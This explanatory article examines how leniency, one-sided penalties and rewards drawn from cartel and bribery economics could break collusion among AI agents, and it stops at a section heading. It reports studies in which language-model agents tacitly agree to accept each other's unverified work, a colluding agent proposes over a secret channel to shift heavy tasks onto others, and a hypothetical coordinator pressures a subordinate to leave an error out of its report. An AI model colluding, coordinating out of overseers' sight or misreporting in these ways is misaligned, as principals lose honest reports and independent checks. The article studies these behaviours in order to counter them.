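# Breaking collusion among AI agents with one-sided penalties and leniency for those who report

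## Why colluding agents keep silent

Collusion is coordination between agents that breaks a principal's rule and benefits the agents at the principal's or others' expense. The principal is whoever sets the rule, judges reports and applies penalties, such as a client, a platform operator or a public authority. Price-fixing cartels and bribery are textbook cases among people, and economists and lawyers have long studied how to break them from the inside. When an offence needs two parties, each can testify against the other, but both stay silent because exposure would get both punished. A principal can try to undo this shared interest in silence by punishing only one party, by sparing or paying whoever reports, or by taking deposits in advance and giving the reporter the others' money. Researchers now propose the same methods for AI agents. For example, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms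 to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adapts leniency programmes and whistleblower rewards from cartel law.

### Collusion and permitted cooperation

Principals want most cooperation between agents, so a definition of collusion has to specify which cooperation is not allowed. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Idowu and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a coordinated departure from prescribed rules to gain an advantage at others' expense. This definition suits reporting schemes better, because an agent can hardly report a breach of a rule that nobody has stated.

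The definition requires neither secrecy nor intent, although people who collude usually do it in secret. Economists distinguish explicit collusion, where the parties talk, from tacit collusion, where they only watch and match each other. Hammond and colleagues point out that intent is hard to ascribe to a simple trading algorithm, and that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not apply to systems that communicate differently from people.

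Harm to other agents is easier to measure. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) takes the value of the agents' joint objective under normal operation and treats a drop below it as the mark of collusion. The baseline is normal operation rather than the best possible solution because even honest agents might not find that solution. On a secret channel, one agent prompted to collude suggested to a partner that they keep nudging the others towards the heavy poster work and take the lighter jobs themselves. Sharing out jobs is a form of cooperation, but this plan favoured two agents by leaving the heavier work to the rest.

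### Two agents that stop checking each other

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) built a game in which language-model agents come to collude without being told to. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages with other agents. Two agents play ten episodes and remember everything that has happened. In each episode, an agent solves its own task, such as checking a piece of code for bugs, and then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows a reviewer to accept the work only after receiving the complete log of the other agent's tool calls. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the game, reports that a log typically runs to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, while five rounds of 200-character messages carry only about 1,000. The complete log therefore never arrives, and the reviewer can follow the rule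 only by rejecting the work.

The reward encourages agents to break the rule. An agent gets 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct, and the model that Luo and colleagues tested got about 87% of its tasks right. Accepting everything therefore earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting as the rule requires earns 1.3. An agent that follows the rule learns after most episodes that its verdict was wrong. By the fourth episode of one run, an agent had written in its private notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and it accepted the work; its partner had reached the same conclusion.

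*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports the original study's result, which was collusion in 94% of trajectories (full runs of the game) across 10 models. Some pairs agreed in their messages to accept each other's work; in others, one agent privately relaxed the rule. The 94% is a generous count because a trajectory is considered collusive if both agents accept in even one episode. Luo and colleagues calculated the rates per episode from the published runs on ten of the fifty task sequences and found that they ranged from 14% (Gemma 4 31B) to 85% (Gemini 3.7 Flash).

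The agents arguably just found a sensible way around an impossible rule. Cahyono calls the first acceptances a reasonable adaptation and treats their persistence in later experiments as the problem. But the habit does harm the principal. In the runs by Luo and colleagues, untrained agents accepted incorrect work in 10.5% of their verdicts. When the same researchers lifted the message limit so that a log could get through, accepting correct work after reading the log was what the principal wanted. Whether an acceptance counts as collusion therefore depends on the evidence behind it.

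The game gives agents no way to report collusion to the principal. Even if it did, neither agent would have a reason to report, since doing so would end a run of well-paid verdicts and expose those the reporter gave.

### The reporting game

Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* explains why a principal should care about that missing reason. Partners in an offence have to coordinate and monitor each other, so each ends up holding information about the other's offence, whereas a lone offender can make sure that nobody is watching. The principal's problem is therefore how to get the partners to reveal evidence they already have.

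A small model shows what stands in the way. Take one agent in a colluding pair, after the offence. It has already gained g, and it expects a further gain V if the collusion goes on. The principal detects the offence without any report with probability p, and then applies a penalty F. Silence is worth

g + V − pF.

An agent that reports gives up V. It pays a fraction φ of the penalty, may collect a reward R, and may suffer a loss L if others retaliate. Reporting is worth

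g − φF + R − L.

The gain g appears in both expressions and drops out of the comparison. The agent reports if

R + (p − φ)F > V + L.

Suppose g = 10, F = 20 and p = 0.1, with no future gain (V = 0) and no retaliation (L = 0). Under equal penalties, the reporter bears the full penalty (φ = 1) and receives no reward (R = 0). Its expected payoff is 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8 if it stays silent and 10 − 20 = −10 if it reports, so no agent that cares about its payoff would report.

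A heavier penalty makes this worse. With φ = 1, the penalty enters the inequality as (p − 1)F, which is negative, so doubling F to 40 widens the gap between silence and reporting from 18 points to 36. A principal who relies on the penalty alone has to make collusion unprofitable on average, which at p = 0.1 takes a penalty above 100. Once the reporter's share φ falls below p, the term becomes positive and raising F favours reporting. With φ = 0 and the original penalty of 20, reporting pays 10 and silence pays 8. Spagnolo makes the same point about cartels, where leniency can undermine the members' loyalty at sanctions far below those needed to make the cartel unprofitable.

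The future gain V can easily be much larger than these numbers. In the joint-task game, an agent that goes back to rejecting loses about 7.4 points per episode on its own verdicts (8.7 minus 1.3), so V is close to 30 with four episodes left. At p = 0.1, cancelling the reporter's penalty would then be enough only if the penalty were above about 300. With a smaller penalty, the principal also has to add a reward.

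If the partner, assumed silent so far, instead reports with probability q, a silent agent escapes punishment only if the principal misses the offence and the partner doesn't report it. The chance that silence ends in punishment therefore rises from p to p + (1 − p)q. In *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information*, Harrington names two corresponding reasons for a firm to apply for leniency. It may expect the authority to convict it anyway (the prosecution effect) or expect another firm to apply (the pre-emption effect).

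With the same numbers, and with the reporter's share φ the same whether or not the partner also reports, the payoffs are as follows.

| Chance q that the partner reports | Silence | Reporting, full penalty (φ = 1) | Reporting, half penalty (φ = 0.5) | Reporting, no penalty (φ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |

Under full penalties, expecting the partner to report never makes reporting the better choice, and at q = 1 reporting and silence tie. Under the half penalty, both agents stay silent and get 8 if they trust each other, but both report and get 0 if each expects the other to report. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Reporting becomes the better choice when q rises above about 0.44.

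*Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) finds this split in a fuller model of two offenders. Mild leniency leaves two equilibria, silence and reporting, and works only if the offenders settle on reporting. Silence is better for both, but reporting is safer for an agent that has no idea what its partner will do (in the table, at q = 0.5, reporting yields 0 and silence −1). Strong leniency removes the silent equilibrium. A principal therefore has to offer more leniency if it expects its agents to trust each other than if it expects them to be suspicious.

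### Three claims about a working scheme

People who say that a scheme "breaks" collusion may mean any of three things.

Reporting is a *dominant strategy* if it is an agent's best choice whatever its partner does. In the table, reporting is dominant when φ = 0 but not when φ = 0.5.

Saying that *silence by all is not an equilibrium* is weaker than saying that reporting is dominant, because it requires only that an agent gain by reporting when everybody else is silent. In the table, either both statements hold or neither does, because silence gets worse as q rises while the reporter's terms stay the same. The weaker statement can hold alone if a second report removes the first reporter's protection. Suppose that the principal spares a lone reporter but punishes both agents in full if both report, and that reporting lowers an agent's payoff by L = 1. If the partner is silent, reporting yields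 9 and silence 8, so mutual silence cannot last. If the partner reports, reporting yields −11 and silence −10, so each agent wants to be the only informer and reporting is not dominant. Landeo and Spier describe nearly the same policy from Feess and Walzl (2004), with immunity for a lone reporter and almost none when two report.

Even when reporting is the dominant strategy, expecting a report may not stop agents from starting to collude. With φ = 0 for every reporter, both agents in the example can collude, report, and keep 10 each, which beats the zero they would get by obeying the rule. To prevent this, the principal has to take back the gain or limit leniency. If it spares only the first to report and each agent is equally likely to be first, colluding is worth 10 − 20/2 = 0 on average. Any penalty above 20 makes colluding a loss, which deters an agent that can anticipate it.

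A scheme is meant to deter collusion in this way, which makes its success hard to observe. Spagnolo notes that complete success would reduce the number of detected cartels to zero, and that convictions could also rise simply because there are more cartels. In the simplest models, nobody reports once the scheme is known, because a cartel either survives the threat and stays quiet or never forms. Reports reappear when circumstances change unexpectedly, or when some offences are tempting enough to commit anyway. In Landeo and Spier's model, offenders who still go ahead under the best policy all report at once. A principal therefore cannot tell from the number of reports alone whether its agents have stopped colluding or have only kept quiet about it.

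### What every scheme needs

Leniency requires the parties to have separate interests. Spagnolo argues that it deters most when a member's interest differs most from the group's. The joint-task game suits leniency poorly because Luo and colleagues define its reward as one sum over both verdicts, which both agents observe. A penalty taken out of that sum would hit the reporter as well as the partner, so a principal would first have to give each agent a separate reward.

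The principal must also keep its promise of leniency, and the agents must believe that it will. A report gives the principal evidence against the reporter too, so it could punish both agents. In Landeo and Spier's model, the agency therefore publicly commits to its policy before anyone decides whether to offend. By contrast, the first American leniency programme for cartels, from 1978, left officials wide discretion over who would get leniency, and by Spagnolo's account very few firms applied.

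Finally, the principal must be able to check reports. If it cannot tell true accusations from false ones, rewards encourage agents to invent offences, and obedient agents are as likely to be punished as guilty ones. Checking is easy in the joint-task game, where Luo and colleagues split the log into 50-character segments and count it as delivered if at least 99% of them appear verbatim in the partner's messages. But a principal who can run that test on every episode hardly needs an informer, because p is already close to 1. Reporting schemes are worthwhile when offences are hard to find but easy to confirm once someone has said where to look.

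## Punishing only one side of a two-party offence

A one-sided penalty punishes one of two offenders and spares the other. Economists call this asymmetric liability or asymmetric punishment. The best-known proposal for one comes from India, where Basu (2011), then chief economic adviser at the finance ministry, argued in *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe* that paying certain bribes should be legal. According to The New York Times' *Should Giving a Bribe Be Legal?* (2021), the idea caused a furor, and two members of parliament wrote to the prime minister in protest.

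Basu limits the proposal to what he calls harassment bribes, which people pay to get something they are already entitled to. For example, a tax officer withholds a refund until the taxpayer pays him, or an exporter with all the right papers has to pay for customs clearance. The giver and the official are a coerced pair, in which one party is pressured into taking part and loses by it. In a willing pair both parties gain, as when a builder bribes an official for a public contract that should have gone to someone else.

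India's 1988 law treated giving and taking a bribe as equally wrong, with six months to five years in prison for either. For harassment bribes, Basu proposes that the giver pay no fine and the taker pay twice the old fine, which keeps the total punishment the same. If a court established the bribery, the taker would also have to return the bribe.

### From the report back to the demand

The argument for the proposal works backwards from the last decision to the first. In this example, an official demands a bribe of 6 for a licence that is worth 16 to an applicant who is entitled to it. After paying, she is 6 worse off than if she had received it without a bribe, but 10 better off than with no licence, so g = 10, as in the reporting game. The other numbers are also the same as in that game (F = 20, p = 0.1), and we assume for now that a report always leads to a conviction.

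Equal penalties again give her 8 for silence and −10 for reporting. Under Basu's rule, she gets the 6 back if she reports, which leaves her with 16. Silence leaves her with 10, or 10.6 counting the one-in-ten chance that the authorities find the bribe themselves and return it, so she reports. The official can foresee that she will report and that he would then have to return the 6 and pay another 40. He would therefore refuse a bribe, so he has no reason to ask for one.

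The official is deterred by the near certainty that the applicant will report him. The doubled fine alone would not be enough. If she kept quiet, his expected profit would be 6 − 0.1 × (6 + 40) = 1.4, and he would still ask for the bribe. Basu expects givers to prepare to report by secretly photographing the payment or noting the numbers on the banknotes.

The official must also know the rule before he acts. Basu rejects retroactive pardons because an official who took a bribe under the old law had no reason to fear that the giver would report him. Such a pardon would only lead people to hope for another.

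The refund matters because immunity alone gives the applicant no reason to report. She gets 10 whether she reports or not, since she pays no fine either way, so even a slight inconvenience would keep her quiet. The table shows her payoffs under several ways of breaking the tie.

| Rule for the giver | Silence | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Equal penalties | 8 | −10 |
| Immunity in all cases | 10 | 10 |
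| Immunity in all cases, bribe returned after any conviction | 10.6 | 16 |
| Immunity in all cases, reward of 1 for reporting | 10 | 11 |
| Immunity only for givers who report | 8 | 10 |
| Immunity and refund only for givers who report | 8 | 16 |

Granting immunity only to those who report breaks the tie by making silence worse than reporting. It costs the principal nothing and works even if nobody can establish how much money changed hands. This is the reporting game with φ = 0.

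### Whether the applicant gets her licence

In Basu's argument, the official ends up not asking for money, but the applicant may still not get the licence she wants. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo (2014), in *Legalizing Bribe Giving*, model this as a game between an entrepreneur who deserves a licence and a civil servant who can withhold it. The entrepreneur chooses whether to offer a bribe, and the civil servant chooses whether to take it and whether to issue the licence. If they make a deal, they exchange the money and the licence simultaneously, and each then chooses whether to report.

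The outcome depends on whether the civil servant minds the paperwork of issuing a licence more than the risk of losing his job for withholding it. In a badly run office he minds the paperwork more, so he issues licences only for bribes, and Basu's rule ends both the bribes and the licences. In a better-run office, the risk of dismissal is enough that a civil servant who met only one entrepreneur would issue the licence anyway. The entrepreneur could ignore his demand for a bribe, so there would be no bribes for the rule to stop.

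To explain why officials in decent offices still collect bribes, Dufwenberg and Spagnolo let the civil servant meet a long line of entrepreneurs, each of whom knows how he treated the others. If he once gives way to somebody who hasn't paid, nobody will pay again. Suppose that giving way would spare him a risk worth 3, that each future bribe is worth 6, and that he gives the next encounter a weight δ relative to the present one. Holding out pays if

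3 ≤ 6δ/(1 − δ),

which is true whenever δ is at least one third. A moderately patient official can therefore make everybody pay for something he would rather hand out than withhold.

Basu's rule breaks this arrangement. Each entrepreneur comes only once and doesn't care about the official's reputation, so each would pay the bribe and then report it. The official can no longer collect anything, so he has no reason to keep up the threat and issues the licences for free. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo consider this case the most plausible and the closest to what Basu had in mind.

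The rule relies on givers who don't deal with officials repeatedly. Basu himself expects bribery to survive among serial givers, such as agents who deal with officials for clients, because an agent who exposes one official loses the trust of the others. For such an agent, V is large even though the bribes are extorted. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo find that if the same giver and official meet repeatedly and both are patient, the rule no longer deters bribery, and that restoring deterrence would take something like a large reward.

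### Givers who pay and keep quiet

In *The bribing game*, a newspaper article replying to Basu, the economist Jean Drèze (2011) points out that a person facing a demand for a bribe can refuse, pay and report, or pay and keep quiet. Immunity makes both kinds of payment more attractive. If reporting brings "huge litigation costs", harassment and little chance of justice, people who used to refuse may start paying quietly.

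Drèze's example is a telephone line. Suppose the line is worth 6 to a woman who would feel guilty about breaking the law, and she would give 3 to avoid the guilt. With an expected fine of 2, she would pay a bribe of at most 1. The official needs at least 2.2 to cover his own risk, so they make no deal. If the law lets her pay, the expected fine disappears and, if Drèze is right, so does the guilt. She would then pay up to 6, while the official, whose fine has doubled, needs about 4.4. If reporting him would cost her more than 6, she pays without reporting him, and the reform has led to a bribe that the old law prevented.

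Dufwenberg and Spagnolo propose keeping it illegal to pay a bribe and giving immunity and the refund only to those who report. A woman who plans to keep quiet then still faces the fine and her own conscience, so she would again pay at most 1, and the official would again find no bribe worth asking for. They also show that Drèze's objection holds only if reporting is very burdensome. Where reporting is easy, a giver with immunity would report after paying, so the official would refuse her money.

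The cost of reporting is therefore the harder problem. This cost, C, includes legal fees, lost time and any retaliation by the official or his friends. Under Basu's rule, a giver reports only if the bribe exceeds C, so an official who can guess C will ask for slightly less. Under the conditional rule, the giver reports if the bribe plus the expected fine for silence exceeds C. For the licence applicant with C = 6, the official can safely ask for almost 6 under Basu's rule. Under the conditional rule he has to stay below 4, which is too little to justify his risk, so he doesn't ask.

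The same reasoning suggests that one-sided penalties work better against large bribes than small ones. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo add that an experienced official would demand more from poor people, who find it harder to defend themselves against the police and so have a higher C. A reward could make up for C, but it would tempt people to invent charges, and with petty bribes the programme may cost more than it is worth. The conditional rule may also make the police more inclined to harass a reporter, because she goes to them as an offender, whereas under Basu's rule she has done nothing illegal.

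Reporting is worth less to the applicant when courts are weak. If only four reports in ten led to a conviction, reporting under Basu's rule would raise her chance of a refund from 10% to 40%. With a bribe of 6, that increase is worth 1.8, and she would stay quiet if the trouble of reporting outweighed it.

Courts that take bribes are worse still. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo let both sides bid for the verdict. The applicant would offer at most the 6 she hopes to recover, while the official would offer up to 46 to keep the bribe and escape the fine. Unless a false verdict costs the court more than the difference of 40, the official can buy his acquittal, so the applicant doesn't report. Doubling the fine makes this more likely because he would pay more to escape it.

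Drèze has moral objections too. He thinks the scheme relies on givers who act corruptly twice, first by paying and then by betraying the taker. He also denies that a harassed giver is merely a victim, since she gives up resisting and gets ahead of people who can't or won't pay. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo don't take a position on the morality of the proposal, but they question the dislike of informers, which values loyalty among criminals as much as loyalty among citizens. A principal that only wants to know whether bribes will fall can ignore that dispute, but it still has to consider the givers' own moral views, which affect how many pay and how many report.

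Basu took up the size of bribes in a later paper with Karna Basu and Tito Cordella, *Asymmetric Punishment as an Instrument of Corruption Control* (2014), where giver and taker bargain over the amount. If nothing they do affects the chance of detection, the way the law divides the punishment between them doesn't change how much bribery occurs, because the pair cares about the combined expected fine and can adjust the bribe to share it. If the giver can affect detection, moving the punishment to the taker either ends bribery or leaves it in place with larger bribes. In Dufwenberg and Spagnolo's model, where the official sets the price, bribes shrink if he has to keep them below the cost of reporting, and grow if reporting is so expensive that his only limit is how much a giver who faces no fine will pay.

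### An experiment with coerced givers

In *Letting the Briber Go Free* (2013), Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues tested one-sided penalties on 360 students at three institutions in Hyderabad. Half played officials and half played citizens, once each and for real money. If the official asked for no bribe, both got 500 rupees. Otherwise the official asked for a bribe of up to 200 rupees. If the citizen refused, the citizen got 50 rupees and the official got 450. A citizen who paid could report the bribe, which raised the official's chance of being convicted from 5% to 40%. A convicted official ended up with 200 rupees.

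Under equal liability, the citizen also ended up with 200 after a conviction, while under the one-sided rule the citizen got the bribe back and kept 450. The researchers left the official's fine unchanged because doubling it would have mixed the effect of a heavier fine with that of immunity. Under the one-sided rule, reporting a bribe of B raised a citizen's expected earnings by 0.35B, up to 70 rupees, whereas under equal liability it lowered them by at least 17.5 rupees, however large the bribe.

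Two further versions let officials retaliate. If a citizen reported an official without success, the official could spend 50 rupees to take 150 from the citizen. Citizens still got their bribe back after a conviction in only one of these versions.

| Version | Officials who asked for a bribe | Average demand (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal liability | 17 of 45 (38%) | 152 |
| One-sided penalty | 11 of 45 (24%) | 135 |
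| One-sided penalty, retaliation possible | 17 of 45 (38%) | 149 |
| One-sided penalty, retaliation possible, no refund | 12 of 45 (27%) | 148 |

With immunity, the share of citizens who would pay and report rose from 25% to 59%, and the share who would pay without reporting fell from 58% to 19%. Refusals stayed at roughly one in five, so the experiment gives no sign of the people Drèze worried about, who refuse under the old law and pay under the new one. But refusing cost a citizen most of the money at stake, so those who refused anyway were probably acting on principle and would be the least likely to change their minds.

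The effect on officials, which matters for deterrence, is less certain. The drop from 38% to 24% is a difference of six people, and a difference that large would occur about 8% of the time if the rule had no effect. A quarter of officials still asked for a bribe, even though, given citizens' actual choices, asking for any amount would have earned them less on average than the 500 rupees for not asking. Officials may have found it hard to predict what citizens would do.

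When officials could retaliate, bribe demands returned to their level under equal liability, and reporting fell too. Retaliation brought officials no money, yet 44% of them chose it. The version without a refund is harder to interpret. Citizens reported no more often than under equal liability, yet fewer officials asked for bribes than in the version with a refund, where citizens had more reason to report. With 45 officials in each group, that difference may be due to chance.

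Citizens also tended to report large bribes and let small ones pass, even though reporting in the one-sided version cost them nothing and would have raised their expected earnings. Abbink and colleagues think citizens saw small demands as acceptable and large ones as unfair. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo expect the same pattern because of the cost of reporting, so officials who keep their demands small may be protected for both reasons.

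### Laws in India and China

Before Basu wrote, Section 24 of India's 1988 Act already protected bribe givers from prosecution if they testified against the official. By Basu's account, a court ruled in 2008 that this applied only to givers who had paid unwillingly and to trap the official, so the clause was becoming useful mainly for sting operations.

In 2018, the Indian parliament amended the Act in a way that resembles Dufwenberg and Spagnolo's conditional rule. Giving a bribe remains a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The law exempts givers who paid under compulsion if they report the payment within seven days.

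The deadline for reporting creates a difficulty that the models leave out. Basu's giver reports after she has what she paid for, and Dufwenberg and Spagnolo's entrepreneur gets the licence at the moment of payment. But an applicant who pays today for a licence due next month has to report while the official can still withhold it. If she waits, she loses her immunity and again has the same reason as the official to keep the bribe secret. The rule should therefore work better for services delivered on the spot than for slow ones, unless the authorities also ensure that people who report get what they are owed.

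China has had leniency and one-sided penalties for bribery since a reform in 1997. In *Leniency, Asymmetric Punishment and Corruption*, Perrotta Berlin, Qin and Spagnolo document a large and stable fall in prosecuted cases after the reform. They note that the fall is consistent with the authorities finding fewer offences and, under specific assumptions, with better deterrence.

### When both parties gain

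The Indian exemption applies only to people compelled to give bribes, and Basu draws a similar line. He opposes full immunity for a firm that bribes an official to win a public contract, because the firm would keep something it should never have had. He still favours a much heavier punishment for the official, whom he sees as a gatekeeper selling what he should protect.

Willing givers lose what they bought if they report. Suppose that the 16 in the earlier example is the value of an undeserved contract, for which a firm paid 6. If the firm reports under the conditional rule, it gets its 6 back but loses the contract, so its net gain is zero, whereas staying silent is worth 8. The firm therefore stays silent even when offered full immunity and a full refund. If it hopes for more contracts from the same official, V grows and the gap widens.

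The principal could close the gap by promising to let the firm keep the contract if it reports. In theory the principal would lose nothing, since an official who expects to be reported won't sell a contract. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo don't believe that any government could keep such a promise, and give the example of a licence to turn the Grand Canyon into a driving range. They propose instead to cancel the contract and pay the firm what the contract was worth to it. In the numerical example, any reward above 8 would lead the firm to report, and their rule would pay 16.

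Even a large reward can be worth paying, because it has to match only the briber's private gain, not the harm to the public. If a bad contractor would do damage of 100, Dufwenberg and Spagnolo's formula justifies a reward of up to 100 − 16 = 84. For people who buy a driving licence without learning to drive, they suggest a reward equal to the cost of the lessons and of getting the licence legally. On this reasoning, one-sided penalties could do more good against willing pairs than against coerced ones, since ending the deal also prevents the damage. But the argument depends entirely on the reward, and a firm could offer bribes just to report them and collect it. This is harmless only while officials expect such offers and refuse them.

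A one-sided penalty without an adequate reward can increase corruption. Engel, Görg and Yu (2012), in *Symmetric vs. Asymmetric Punishment Regimes for Bribery*, ran a laboratory game in which a citizen could offer a bribe and the official could decide in the citizen's interest in return. According to Abbink and colleagues, corrupt exchanges were more frequent under asymmetric than equal punishment.

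One likely reason is that immunity helps the briber enforce the deal. An official who has taken the money may be tempted to keep it and do nothing. Under equal penalties, the briber's threat to report him is hardly credible, because the briber would be punished too. Immunity makes the threat credible, so the official delivers, and a briber who expects this is more willing to pay. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo's model excludes this possibility because the money and the licence change hands at the same time.

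If this is what happened, the stage of the deal at which each penalty applies matters. Lambsdorff and Nell (2007), in *Fighting Corruption with Asymmetric Penalties and Leniency*, vary penalties by both role and stage. For example, if the law punishes an official lightly for taking money and heavily for delivering the favour, an official who has been paid does best to keep the money and not deliver the favour. A briber who foresees this will not pay. For this to work, the briber must remain liable until he has received the favour, or else he could get it by threatening to report the official. After that, the principal can offer him leniency, because his report can only hurt the official.

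All of this assumes that a principal can tell the two kinds of pair apart, and Drèze complains that Basu never explains how. The law may also change which kind occurs. An official who both judges applications and issues licences can demand bribes from applicants who qualify or sell licences to those who don't. Oak (2015), in *Legalization of Bribe Giving when Bribe Type Is Endogenous*, therefore models the type of bribe as a choice. Immunity for harassed applicants alone might encourage applicants to meet the requirements, since those who did would no longer have to pay a bribe as well. It might also push officials towards selling undeserved licences, whose buyers have good reason to keep quiet. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo suggest introducing the scheme for both kinds of bribe together to reduce this risk.

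### Which kind of pair AI agents form

An AI agent could coerce another into colluding if it controls something the other needs. For example, a coordinating agent might refuse to release a tool until a subordinate agent agreed to leave an error out of its report. Basu's scheme would carry over fairly well to such cases. The principal would punish only the coordinator and give the subordinate the tool once it reported the coercion. The principal would also have to make sure the coordinator couldn't retaliate.

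The colluding agents described so far look more like willing pairs. In the joint-task game, both agents profit from accepting each other's work, and neither can force the other to do so. No money has changed hands, so the principal has no payment to refund to make up for the lost future gain V. Both colluders in *Colosseum* also stood to gain. The plan would have hurt the agents left with the heavier work, but they took no part in the secret messages and had nothing to testify about.

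A one-sided penalty also requires the principal to decide beforehand which side to punish, which is a problem when the agents have identical roles. In bribery, the choice is easy because the official holds a position of trust. In the joint-task game, each agent both submits work and reviews the other's. If the principal punished only reviewers, each agent would still be liable for the work it accepted, so reporting its partner would invite a report in return. The principal could instead assign one agent to write and the other to review, and punish only the reviewer. But the writer still benefits when a lax reviewer accepts its work, so it would report only if the reward exceeded what it expected to gain from further acceptances.

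## Leniency for the first to report

A principal can use a one-sided penalty against two agents with identical roles without deciding beforehand which of them to punish. It can announce that the first to report will get leniency and that the other will bear the full penalty. The rule treats both agents alike until one reports, and that report determines which one it punishes in full.

Competition authorities use this rule against cartels. Leslie's *Cartels, Agency Costs, and Finding Virtue in Faithless Agents* gives the example of the auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's, which American officials long suspected of collusion. In 1995, both houses stopped competing for sellers and announced fixed commission rates. An investigation found too little evidence to prove collusion until Christie's handed over about 500 pages, mostly its former chief executive's notes on illegal meetings with his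 counterpart at Sotheby's. Christie's got amnesty, while the chairman of Sotheby's went to prison.

Because leniency works by setting each colluder's interest against the group's, Spagnolo argues for concentrating the whole benefit of reporting on one of them.

### Silence by both or reports by both

This example returns to the reporting game, with a gain of g = 10, a penalty of F = 20 and a detection chance of p = 0.1. Each agent also expects a future gain of V = 12 if neither reports. The first agent to report receives no penalty, and if both report, each is equally likely to be first.

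If both stay silent, each can expect 10 + 12 − 2 = 20. An agent that reports alone keeps its 10 but loses the future gain, while its silent partner ends up with 10 − 20 = −10. If both report, each gets 10 or −10 with equal probability, or 0 on average. The last row of the table adds a reward of 11 for the first reporter.

| The agent's choice | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
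| Stay silent | 20 | −10 |
| Report, with immunity for the first | 10 | 0 |
| Report, with immunity and a reward of 11 for the first | 21 | 5.5 |

With immunity alone, an agent does best to copy its partner, so both staying silent and both reporting are equilibria. Reporting is the better choice only if the agent thinks its partner is more likely than not to report, so it is not a dominant strategy.

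A large enough reward removes the equilibrium in which both agents stay silent. The condition in the reporting game requires R + (p − φ)F to exceed V + L, which here means a reward above 10. With a reward of 11, an agent does better by reporting whatever its partner does. The principal can fund the reward from the partner's fine of 20.

Without such a reward, the outcome again depends on how far the agents trust each other. Harrington (2008), in *Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs*, assumes that firms stay silent whenever silence is an equilibrium, because all of them are better off that way. Spagnolo, in *Divide et Impera*, also considers how risky it is to rely on a partner, using a concept from the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten. In the table, reporting and silence are equally risky, because they have the same expected payoff when the chance that the partner reports is one half. If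 V fell below 12, reporting would become the safer choice, even though both agents would still be better off if neither reported. This risk can deter collusion even without a reward.

Sparing only the first agent to report discourages waiting, because an agent that waits too long ends up with −10. This fits Spagnolo's finding that leniency makes collusion riskier when only the first reporter can have it. If every reporter were spared, a reporter would get 10 whatever its partner did, and reporting would be the better choice once the chance of the partner's reporting passed one third. But an agent that could wait for its partner to report and then follow on the same terms would also get 10, so it would lose nothing by staying silent until then.

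### How patient colluders have to be

V, which has been a fixed number so far, depends on how long the collusion would last and how much the agents care about later gains. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005), in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels*, work this out for two firms that interact repeatedly in a market. In each period, a firm earns m if both keep to the cartel price and d if it undercuts the other. Competitive profit is set at zero. The discount factor δ is again the weight a firm gives the next period relative to the present one, so patient firms have a high δ.

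If a firm undercuts, both compete from then on. It still risks a fine for having joined the agreement in that period. Without leniency, collusion lasts only if sticking to it forever is worth at least as much as undercutting once:

(m − pF)/(1 − δ) ≥ d − pF,

which is the same as

δ ≥ (d − m)/(d − pF).

Leniency changes the right-hand side of the first line. A firm that undercuts has already ended the cartel, so it may as well report too, and it will if the reduced fine φF is below the expected fine pF. Collusion then lasts only if

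(m − pF)/(1 − δ) ≥ d − φF,

or

δ ≥ (d − m + (p − φ)F)/(d − φF).

Suppose m = 10, d = 20, F = 20 and p = 0.1. This detection rate is realistic for cartels. Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026), in *Swimming in Dark Water*, cite studies that put the chance of detection and conviction at around 10–20% a year. Without leniency, collusion lasts if δ is at least 10/18, or about 0.56. With full immunity, the threshold rises to 12/20, or 0.60, so immunity breaks up only cartels whose members have a δ between 0.56 and 0.60. At p = 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.63 and 0.70, so immunity does more when the risk of detection is already high. Aubert and colleagues conclude that reduced fines work only where collusion would be fragile anyway.

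Patient firms need a reward on top of immunity before they will report. At δ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, continued collusion is worth 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80, while undercutting and reporting with full immunity brings 20. The principal would have to add a reward of 60, three times the fine. As δ approaches 1, the required reward grows without limit.

If the reward for reporting comes out of the fine, a heavier fine makes continued collusion worth less and reporting worth more. The table shows how high the fine must be to end collusion at δ = 0.9, with everything else unchanged.

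| Policy | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| Making collusion unprofitable on average | above 100 |
| Making undercutting pay, without leniency | above 89 |
| Full immunity for the first reporter | above 80 |
| Immunity plus the partner's whole fine as a reward | above 40 |

With the reward, even a principal that never inspects (p = 0) could break this cartel by setting the fine above 80. Without inspections, immunity alone would be useless, because a silent firm would have no penalty to fear. The central result of Spagnolo's paper is that if the first reporter gets the others' fines, a high but finite fine can deter all collusion without spending on inspections. His later work with Buccirossi suggests that, with rewards, the lowest fine that deters at all is less than a tenth of earlier estimates of the optimal fine.

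These calculations assume that nobody knows when the collusion will end. In the joint-task game, colluding is worth about 7.4 points per episode to each agent. Suppose both know the tenth episode is the last, each has its own reward, and the first to report escapes a fine of 20 points. After the tenth episode neither has anything to lose by reporting, so both would report, and each would lose 10 points on average. That is more than each gains from the last episode, so both would rather report after the ninth. The same reasoning applies to the ninth episode, and so on back to the first. Immunity can therefore work without a reward for reporting if the agents know when the collusion will end and reason that far ahead.

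### Why more leniency can help a cartel

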